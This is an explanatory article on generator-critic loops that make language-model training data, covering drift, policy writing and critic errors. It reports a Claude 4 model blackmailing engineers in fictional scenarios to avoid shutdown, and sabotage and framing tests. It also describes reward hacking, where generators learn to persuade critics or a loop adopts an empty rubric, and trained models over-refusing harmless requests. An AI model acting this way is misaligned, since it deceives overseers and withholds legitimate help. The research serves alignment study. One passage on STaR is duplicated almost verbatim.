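# Generator-critic loops for producing language-model training data, and whether they drift

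## What a generator-critic loop is and how it developed

A generator-critic loop uses language models to make training data for a language model. One model, the generator, writes several candidate texts for each prompt, and a critic scores them. The critic may be a second model, the same model in another role, or an ordinary computer program. It often scores candidates against a written policy, a set of rules or principles that describes a good answer. The generator is then trained on the best-scoring candidates, and the updated generator writes the candidates for the next round.

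Much of the appeal of generator-critic loops is their low cost. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that a human preference judgement costs one to ten dollars or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. The worry is that a generator trained on its own texts, approved only by a critic, could drift, moving a little further from what its builders wanted with each round, while nobody reads enough of the output to notice.

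### One round, and the next

Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions about medicines. Its written policy requires direct answers, a source for any dosage, and a plain admission when the evidence is weak. Each round of the loop starts with prompts, such as a question about whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The generator writes sixteen candidate answers to each prompt, and the critic scores each answer out of ten against the policy. A selection rule then uses the scores to choose the training set, for instance by keeping the best two answers to each prompt. The round ends with training, which makes the generator more likely to produce answers like the ones selected. Ten thousand prompts yield twenty thousand training texts, and no one has to read any of them for the loop to run.

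The second round repeats the five steps with candidates from the changed generator, so both improvements and errors from the first round carry over. If the generator initially solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, 32 attempts have about a 15% chance of including a success. If training on other problems raises the rate to one in 20, the chance becomes 81%, and the hard problem will probably enter the training set for the first time. Similarly, a wrong dosage that the critic misses in round one appears more often among the candidates in round two.

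### The training terms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can give sixteen different candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the more probable tokens.

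Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt $x$ and a finished text $y$ and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The model learns to imitate all of the text, including its tone, length and mistakes.

Preference training uses pairs, a winning text $y_w$ and a losing text $y_l$ for the same prompt. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

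where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. In words: make the winner more likely relative to the loser, measured from where the model began.

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly, adjusting the weights to raise the average score of sampled texts. In a common version, the trainer samples a group of candidates for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each candidate's score, then raises the probability of those above the mean and lowers the rest. Standard reinforcement learning always samples from the newest weights, whereas the loop described here finishes a large batch before it trains. This is mostly an engineering difference, since reinforcement learning against a model critic is a generator-critic loop with very many, very short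 rounds. The same worries apply to it.

The source of the score depends on the task. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Advice about ibuprofen has no answer key, so a language model acts as judge. It receives the prompt, the candidate and the policy, and writes an assessment that ends in a score. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while model-made preference data is low-noise and high-bias. The bias is a concern over many rounds because it pushes in the same direction every time, whereas noise tends to average out across thousands of texts.

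### Three neighbours of the loop

One-off filtering also uses a generator and a critic, but it does not feed the results back into another round. Developers generate texts, discard the bad ones and train a model once on the rest, so any errors that survive the filter harm only that round of training.

Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model does not change, so the weaker model's faults never reach the source of the data. When a stronger model exists, distillation is often a better choice than a generator-critic loop. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with Google's PaLM 2 models that a small model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own. The loop matters most to developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy.

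A model can also criticise and revise an answer while its weights stay fixed. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call this inference refinement and treat it separately from training. Neither the gains nor the errors last beyond the conversation, but the process does give a preview, without any training, of what happens when a model gets only its own feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording. After a single outside check at the third round, their revisions began adding new information again.

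### From STaR to models that write their own prompts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *STaR*, which they believed was the first method for a pretrained language model to improve itself repeatedly using its own writing. They had questions with known answers but no worked reasoning. They gave their generator, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, a few worked examples, and it wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. A program kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. The team trained the model on those, sampled again with the new model, and repeated the process until performance levelled off, starting each training run from the original weights to avoid overfitting. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale, and then removed the hint from the training text.

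On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. The same model trained directly on the answers reached 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model thirty times larger reached 73.0%. The critic's weakness was that it checked only the final answer. A guess among five options is right one time in five, so some bad reasoning got into the training set.

STaR still needed people to supply the questions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could write most of them. The researchers began with a pool of 175 hand-written tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for more. They added a new instruction only if its wording overlapped little with those already there, and used simple rules to remove malformed items. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. One of the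 researchers inspected 200 of them, with an example each, and found only 54% valid in every part. Training on the whole set still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 scored by OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had learned from human annotations. The pool grew over many rounds but the model was trained only once, so strictly this is one-off filtering, though later loops adopted the idea of having the model write its own prompts.

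In the same month, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the written policy. It replaced human labels of harmful answers with a model's judgments, based on about ten principles.

Singh and colleagues then applied STaR's recipe to much larger models and measured how much repeating it helped. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 candidates for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems. It keeps the ones that match the answer key or pass the tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems do not dominate the training data, and fine-tunes the original model on them. On mathematics, the larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so repeating the process helped slightly.

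On the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made test results worse even as performance on the training problems kept improving, and the authors suspect overfitting to a small problem set. They also tried continuing from the previous round's weights instead of going back to the original model. This produced about the same scores on the programming problems but clearly worse scores on HumanEval, a separate coding test. The result is a small, early measurement of drift, because a related skill got worse while the score being trained for did not.

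In all this work the critic stayed fixed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model both to write the candidates and to judge them, so each round of training changed the generator and the critic together.

Since 2025, several groups have had models write the prompts as well. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invents small programming puzzles and solves them, while a Python interpreter determines the correct answers. The model earns no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For other puzzles, the reward is one minus the success rate, which favours hard puzzles that it can still sometimes solve. R-Zero, also from 2025, replaces the interpreter with a majority vote over the solver's answers. According to *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), R-Zero keeps a problem only if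 its solve rate falls within a manually set range.

Other papers soon restored some outside input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written example tasks to R-Zero's loop, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) takes its feedback from a search environment. The newest paper in this line, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), trains the generator, the prompt writer and the judge in turn. J-Zero was still improving at round ten, whereas R-Zero had peaked at round two. With the judge frozen, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds.

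### Four things called drift

Researchers use the one word for at least four different processes.

A generator-critic loop can lose variety even when neither the generator nor the critic makes a mistake. If the loop keeps the best two of sixteen answers, round after round, the answers about ibuprofen start to open with the same sentence, and unusual but sound advice disappears. Model collapse, in which a model degrades after being trained repeatedly on model-generated data, similarly begins with the loss of rare kinds of output.

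A generator can converge on its critic's mistakes when the critic repeatedly misses the same error. For example, a critic might never detect that a dosage applies only to adults. If the generator already overlooks this limit occasionally, each round of approval makes the mistake more common. The danger is greatest when the generator and critic share weights and therefore errors. Chen and colleagues cite work in which rewarding a model based on its own confidence reinforced the mistakes it was most confident about.

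The generator can also learn to convince the critic, a form of reward hacking, by taking up habits it barely had before. If the critic favours answers with sources, it will also favour answers with invented sources until somebody checks them. Length is a familiar real example, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that judges tend to favour wordy answers. The critic's false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates it accepts, stays about the same across rounds if the critic only has a blind spot, but rises if the generator is learning to persuade it.

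Fine-tuning trains a model on whole texts, so the model can also pick up traits that nobody scored but that happen to accompany high scores. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that rationales in later rounds looked less and less like the original examples unless those examples stayed in the prompt, and they already called this "drift". Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model in their puzzle loop occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, although the reward concerned only code and formatting. They did not measure whether the loop had made such passages more frequent, so this is only a warning sign.

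Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Raising the sampling temperature restores variety, but when Zelikman's group tried it, more candidates reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models performed worse.

### Can a loop add anything?

The optimistic and the pessimistic expectation both follow from one formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the critic's score and $p_t$ the generator in round $t$, the ideal target for training in that round, as Singh and colleagues derive it, is

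$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; r(x,y)\,p_t(y\mid x)$$

With a score of 1 for accept and 0 for reject, this removes the rejected texts and scales up the probabilities of the others. If the critic accepts a share $a$ of candidates, the generator's distribution moves by $\log_2(1/a)$ bits, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between distributions. Accepting half the candidates moves it by one bit, and accepting a tenth moves it by about 3.3 bits. Optimists point out that these bits are real information from the critic. When the critic is an answer key, the bits are information about which answers are correct.

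The same line can also be read pessimistically, since a text with probability zero stays at zero and any two accepted texts keep their relative odds. A second ideal round with the same prompts and critic changes nothing, because the generator now produces only texts that pass.

Later rounds can still improve the model because actual training falls short of the ideal. Sampling misses things, and practice on one problem carries over to others. GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR raised that to 32%, and after sixteen rounds the model scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. Without hints, it generally mastered each length only after the shorter one. I don't think this is just amplification, but the training used an answer key to correct every step.

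Actual training falls short of the ideal, so later rounds can still help, because sampling misses some solutions and practice on one problem carries over to others. One round of STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and after sixteen rounds the model scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. Without hints, it generally mastered each length only after the shorter one. It is hard to call this mere amplification, though an answer key was correcting every step. The ReST-EM results are more ambiguous. The trained model beat the original however many attempts each had per problem, but its lead was usually widest at a single attempt, as one would expect if training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

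Without an answer key, the pessimists have the stronger case. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, sets the reward equal to the log-probability that the model gives a text. The ideal update then raises every probability to some power above one and rescales. With a power of two, a generator split 60–40 between two answers moves to 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4 over three updates. The update does not depend on whether the favoured answer is correct. This sharpening helps a model whose most likely answer is usually right, but it reinforces the error wherever that answer is wrong.

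Chu and colleagues ask what new information about quality could enter a loop if every signal comes from one model. Their answer is to add pairs of texts that they rank by how each text was made, without using the judge. But their judge also starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained elsewhere on preference data, so its ten rounds of progress do not show that a loop can improve without outside information.

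Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry", since builders avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. Most of those remedies bring in something from outside the generator, which tends to support the pessimists' view that closed loops degrade. The remaining disagreement is over how much outside input a loop needs. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to run one, and that nobody has yet established how little outside grounding is enough.

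## Writing the policy and generating candidates

In a loop that runs on model-generated text, the written policy may be the largest human contribution. The critic then has to interpret a few sentences to choose which of many thousands of candidates the generator learns from.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose the company with the medicines model writes its policy like this:

1. Answer the question directly.
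2. Give a source for any dosage.
3. Show appropriate caution about risks and weak evidence.

A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and the generator's candidates fall into three kinds:

- **A** is short and correct. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make the tablets work less well, so the user should ask a pharmacist first and consider paracetamol.
- **B** gives the same advice and adds one relevant caveat: with some common combinations of tablets, ibuprofen can damage the kidneys.
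- **C** contains all of B, then moves on to asthma, pregnancy, ulcers, allergies, alcohol and the limits of online information, with three reminders to see a doctor.

The company wants B and would accept A. None of the answers gives a dosage, so rule 2 does not separate them, and the result depends on what "appropriate caution" means. On a narrow reading, a cautious answer names the risks that matter for this question. On a broad reading, it names any risk that might matter to somebody. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

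| Answer | Directness | Caution (narrow) | Total | Caution (broad) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 9 | **18** | 6 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10 | **16** |

A critic that reads rule 3 broadly picks answer C, and the next generator writes more answers like it. Someone checking for scoring errors would find none, because the critic followed the rule as written.

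Real critics seem to lean this way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for the Claude models and asked five open-weight models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. A rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five most disputed. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended to side with the broad one by default. The models were judging compliance rather than choosing between answers, so it is an inference that critics would prefer C.

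A single critic gives little sign that a rule has two readings. In an example from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a model was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. It answered with an unqualified yes under some prompts and an unqualified no under others.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the critic how to interpret the rule, which generally reduced disagreement. The other was to rewrite the rule itself, with the general aim of finding a ruleset $R$ that minimises

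$$\max_s D_R(s)+\lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

Here $D_R(s)$ is the entropy of the verdicts on scenario $s$, which is zero when all the interpreters agree and 0.97 bits when five of them split three to two. The penalty $\Omega(R)$ discourages undesirable rewrites, such as very long ones. Agreement alone is not enough, because five critics that all interpret "caution" broadly would agree perfectly and choose C. Someone at the company still has to read a few winning answers to notice the problem. A better rule 3 might be "Mention a risk only if it would change what this person should do", which counts directly against C.

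### Constitutional AI, step by step

Constitutional AI remains the template for turning a policy into training data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest.

In the first stage, the assistant answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and rewrote the answer. It did this four times per prompt, with a new draw each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

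The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score, which came from a model trained on human judgements, while the helpfulness score fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critiques made no noticeable difference to the scores, but the team kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

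The second stage produced a critic. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model saw both, along with one random principle and a multiple-choice question about which was better. The researchers recorded the probability $t$ that it gave to the first answer, rather than just its choice. They used these probabilities to train a preference model, which assigns a score $s$ to any single answer. In the standard form of this training, the loss for one pair is

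$$-t\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)-(1-t)\log\sigma(s_2-s_1)$$

The loss is smallest when $s_1-s_2=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A label of 0.99 therefore pushes the two scores toward a gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 toward a gap of 0.4. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the smaller gaps help explain why.

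The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. At this stage the critic is the preference model, which no longer receives the constitution as input and reflects it only through the other model's choices in its training data. If the medicines company used this method and then reworded rule 3, it would have to collect new comparisons and retrain the critic.

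With too much training, the assistants became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to hostile prompts. Answer C shows the same problem in a different setting. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and reported that behaviour seemed to improve, but did not measure by how much.

### Pipelines in 2026

A single strong model can now do nearly all of this work. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used Claude Opus 5 as generator, rewriter and scorer. To make one advice conversation, their pipeline goes through these steps:

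1. Opus draws a principle from one section of Claude's constitution and invents a dilemma that tests it, such as a user who could reach a reasonable goal by getting around an oversight rule.
2. It drafts the user's message and a trial answer. A fresh copy of Opus uses the trial answer to spot weaknesses in the message and rewrites the message. The pipeline then throws the trial answer away.
3. Opus answers the new message with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt.
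4. Another fresh copy compares the answer with that section and rewrites it.
5. Opus scores the conversation out of ten for alignment and for realism. Only those with at least 9 and 8 respectively can stay.

The researchers kept 1,960 of 4,000 planned conversations. Opus refused to draft about a tenth of the prompts, and most of the other losses came from filters and limits on stock phrases. The researchers chose the minimum scores after reading a pilot sample themselves. They also kept 16,321 of 18,000 stories about AI characters who behave as the constitution describes.

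They used these texts to train adapters, small sets of added weights, for models of up to eight billion parameters. They also made a control set with almost the same pipeline, replacing the constitution with a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. In the main experiments, a four-billion-parameter model resisted multi-turn attacks about 15 percentage points more often with the constitutional adapters. Subtracting the control adapter from the constitutional one raised the gain to about 30 points, but the model also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often. The control adapter alone made the model easier to break with single-message attacks. So the constitution's content mattered, and synthetic text that seemed harmless weakened the model's resistance to attacks even though the text didn't mention it.

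Strictly speaking, this is distillation, because Opus never trains on what it writes. Anthropic's own process is closer to a loop, with each round spanning a whole model generation. Anthropic said when it published the current constitution in January 2026 that Claude uses the document to write conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which can train future versions of Claude.

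Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe IBM's policy file format, which lists, for each risk, what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. A language model uses the policy and a few example questions to write questions meant to provoke violations. A program removes near-duplicates, then a separate critic, Granite Guardian, keeps only the questions it classifies as unsafe under the policy. The language model then writes a reply to each remaining question, guided by the "may contain" list, and Guardian keeps only the replies it classifies as safe.

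The team also tested the format on people. Five legal and technical staff debated policies for 102 risks, and a sixth person with real authority approved or rejected the results. They ended with 80 policies, mostly because of duplicates and overlaps, and because the approver thought some risks needed no policy. The debaters spent so much time looking for conflicts that IBM built a tool to flag cases where one policy permits what another forbids. The medication policy would benefit from the same exercise, because somebody must decide which warnings are irrelevant before putting "irrelevant warnings" on the "cannot contain" list.

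### Rules or reasons

IBM's lists are easy to check, which is the main argument for rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) grant that rules are also more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and they keep a few absolute rules for the most serious cases. Elsewhere they prefer explained principles, because they think the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't serve the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule to "always advise seeing a doctor" could push the medicines model towards C in the same way.

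Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. To correct this, the team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, used a model as a critic to remove conversations in which the assistant misbehaved, and trained on about 10,000 that passed. They then generated answers to such scenarios with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers more often included an explanation of the ethical reasoning. In a third dataset, which was much less like the test scenarios, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

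| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The rates are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The advice data matched the best test-like data with about 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass these tests.

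The second and third rows matter most for anyone building a loop. Every answer in both sets had passed the same conduct check, but training on one set left five times as much misbehaviour as training on the other. A critic that scores only the assistant's actions cannot select for how well the assistant explains them.

However, the experiment does not cleanly isolate reasons as the cause. The advice pipeline ended with Claude rewriting each answer against the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training, even though the answers still came from a prompt that encouraged constitutional behaviour. Careful rewriting may therefore matter as much as the choice of subject. The tests were also narrow, and the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

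The same team generated documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and trained on those before ordinary chat data. With the best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That is a smaller improvement from a much larger dataset, but none of the documents was written to target the test.

A policy can combine rules and reasons, since the critic and the generator need different things from it. The medicines company could give its critic a checkable rule about relevant risks and ask the generator to explain why a caveat applies. A model trained on Answer B would then learn that some tablets already strain the kidneys, which is more useful for the next question than a habit of adding one warning.

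### The whole policy or one section

Anthropic's constitution is about 34,000 tokens long, so builders must decide how much of it to include in each prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja included only the section behind the relevant principle for advice conversations, but the full text for stories, presumably because a character in a story shows many traits at once.

Whether a critic gets one rule at a time or the whole set also changes how it judges. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's published behaviour rules into 57 statements and had six models judge 500 scenarios, both against each rule separately and against all the rules at once. In one scenario, an assistant says that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation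 when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all the rules.

The researchers score a verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. They call a judge inconsistent on scenario $s$ when

$$Y_R(s)\neq\max_i Y_{r_i}(s)$$

meaning that its verdict on the whole ruleset $R$ differs from its most severe verdict on any single rule $r_i$. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this increase may be simple arithmetic: if each separate judgement had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 of them would flag 44% of innocent scenarios. But the judges also changed their minds about individual rules. Between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the model, showed a significant shift, almost always towards leniency when the other rules were present.

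A lenient verdict can be right, and the researchers had no answer key to check the verdicts against. A critic given only rule 3 of the medication policy has no basis for marking C down for burying the answer, but a critic also given rule 1 does. Showing the critic the whole policy seems better when there are only three rules. If there were fifty, the critic could miss a serious prohibition among rules about tone, so that prohibition should probably be checked separately.

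Asking the judge to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Rewriting the ruleset was more promising in a test with one judge. Two automatically revised versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent, while making 4.0% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exceptions. The company could do the same with a line such as "Rule 1 comes first unless the risk is serious."

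### Temperature, number and spread

A selection rule can only choose among the answers the generator produces. At temperature $T$, the generator's probability for each next token becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at temperature 1. If a direct opening has a 10% chance at temperature 1 and a cautious one has 90%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the direct opening's chance to about 1.2%. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. IBM's example settings use 0.5 for questions, where variety helps, and 0 for replies. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so sixteen attempts would give essentially the same answer. That suits a pipeline that accepts or rejects one reply, but a best-of-sixteen rule needs different answers to choose from.

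A larger batch of candidates is more likely to contain a rare good answer, but also a rare bad one. An extreme version of C that makes up 2% of the output appears in 28% of batches of sixteen and 73% of batches of sixty-four, and a critic with a broad definition of caution will pick it whenever it appears. Increasing the number of candidates before fixing rule 3 would therefore make the problem worse.

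Rewriting answers is an alternative to sampling more of them. Bai and colleagues revised one answer repeatedly, and the 2026 advice pipelines rewrite an answer before scoring it. Rewriting can produce texts that the generator would almost never have written unaided, which selection alone cannot do. It also introduces the rewriter's tendencies into the data.

The prompts need as much planning as the answers. A model that invents questions freely tends to repeat itself, so builders usually divide the policy into parts. Lowet and Kurzeja used 40 principles, ten types of dilemma for each principle and ten situations for each type. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list a hundred document types and split them into several thousand subtypes. Claude could then write several documents of one subtype in a single session, which made repetition less likely. The team also banned overused names such as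 Chen and Sarah. IBM instead varies the example questions. These also need care, because Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* that generated problems inherit traits such as difficulty from the examples.

For the medicines model, the grid might cross the three rules with kinds of question and kinds of patient. It should include many questions that need no warning, such as whether a tablet can be taken with food when the leaflet plainly says yes. If every prompt involves a serious risk, the generator never gets a prompt for which the best answer has no caveats.

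Even a well-planned grid can produce repetitive text. Lowet and Kurzeja found that 33.6% of the system prompts (the background instructions that precede a conversation) in their constitutional data opened with the label "Deployment context:". They traced the label to a phrase in their template, reworded the template, and removed records until fewer than 1% of the prompts opened with it. A critic that reads one text at a time would probably miss this repetition, because each prompt is fine on its own.

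## Scoring candidates and the errors critics make

A critic does more harm by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one, because the generator learns to write more answers like the bad one, while a wrong rejection loses only one training example among thousands. Builders therefore need to know the critic's false-positive rate, which can be high even when the critic's overall agreement with human reviewers is also high.

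### Kinds of critic

The simplest critic gives each answer an absolute score, such as a mark out of ten. This takes only one call per candidate, but the scores tend to bunch at the top. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models scored their own mathematics solutions from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often. If twelve of the sixteen ibuprofen answers score 10, a rule that keeps the best two has to choose at random among those twelve.

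A pairwise critic picks the better of two answers. It needs no scoring scale, but the order of the answers can decide the result. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping two news summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Those models are old, but the usual remedy is still to ask again with the order swapped and treat a disagreement as a tie. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers this way takes 240 calls, while a knockout tournament takes only 30. However, the wrong answers that reach the later rounds of a tournament are the ones the critic is worst at spotting, and Song's group found that those rounds generally added less accuracy than earlier ones.

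A rubric critic turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does every dosage have a source?" A reviewer can then see which rule decided a verdict.

An executable test is an ordinary program, so it gives the same verdict every time and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. For the medicines model, a program could confirm that a cited leaflet exists and contains the stated dosage, but it could hardly decide whether a caveat is relevant. The code around a critic needs testing too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for every rating. A flat 3 was closer to the average reference rating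 than the judge's real scores were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty rubric.

Builders can also ask a panel of models to vote, which costs more and helps only if the members make different mistakes.

These kinds of critic work well together. Song's group kept only the solutions that passed several checks. With the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods of checking raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points separately and by 3.7 points together. Wahi ranks the checks so that a program's rejection always overrides a model's approval. For the medicines company, an answer with an invented source would fail no matter how highly the critic rated the rest.

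### When checking is easier than writing

Training on a critic's choices helps only if the chosen answers are better than the generator's average answer. Song and colleagues call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of generator $f$'s answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the average after critic $g$ filters them. If a generator solves 30% of problems and 45% of the solutions its critic accepts are correct, the gap is 15 points. The gap can be positive even when the same model is both generator and critic, because recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one.

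A finished sudoku is easy to check, since the checker only has to look for repeated numbers. Song's group gave Qwen-2 models 288 four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17 points. The models with up to seven billion parameters gained nothing. The researchers suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics during training but few checked sudokus, so even this easy check requires some general reasoning.

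Trivia is different because a model that cannot produce a fact usually cannot recognise it either. The same four models answered up to 41% of 3,610 factual questions correctly, but filtering improved none of their scores by as much as one point.

When scoring advice about medicines, a critic can see whether an answer is direct by reading it, but it has to recall the correct dosage to judge an unsourced one. If the generator has the dosage wrong, a critic built from the same model probably does too, so the critic should look it up.

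Sometimes a gap exists without any judging. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) shows that a model's most common answer to a problem can be right more often than a single sampled answer. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong ones come up 10% each, a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the right one. Like sharpening, voting fails when the most common answer is wrong.

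Song's group also paired generators with critics of different sizes. Larger critics widened the gap and larger generators narrowed it, since as a loop improves its generator, the remaining mistakes become harder for the critic to spot. When Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on grade-school mathematics with themselves as critics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

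### Self-preference

A critic that shares its weights with the generator might also favour its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and people, and each model tended to prefer its own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models that became better at it also favoured that text more strongly. On one of two datasets, swapping the author labels on the summaries reversed the preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

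However, a model that writes better summaries should prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to the early studies, which did not separate bias from real differences in quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at failures. They took requirements that a program could check, found the answers that failed them, and measured how often each judge wrongly marked the requirement as met. Then they divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers.

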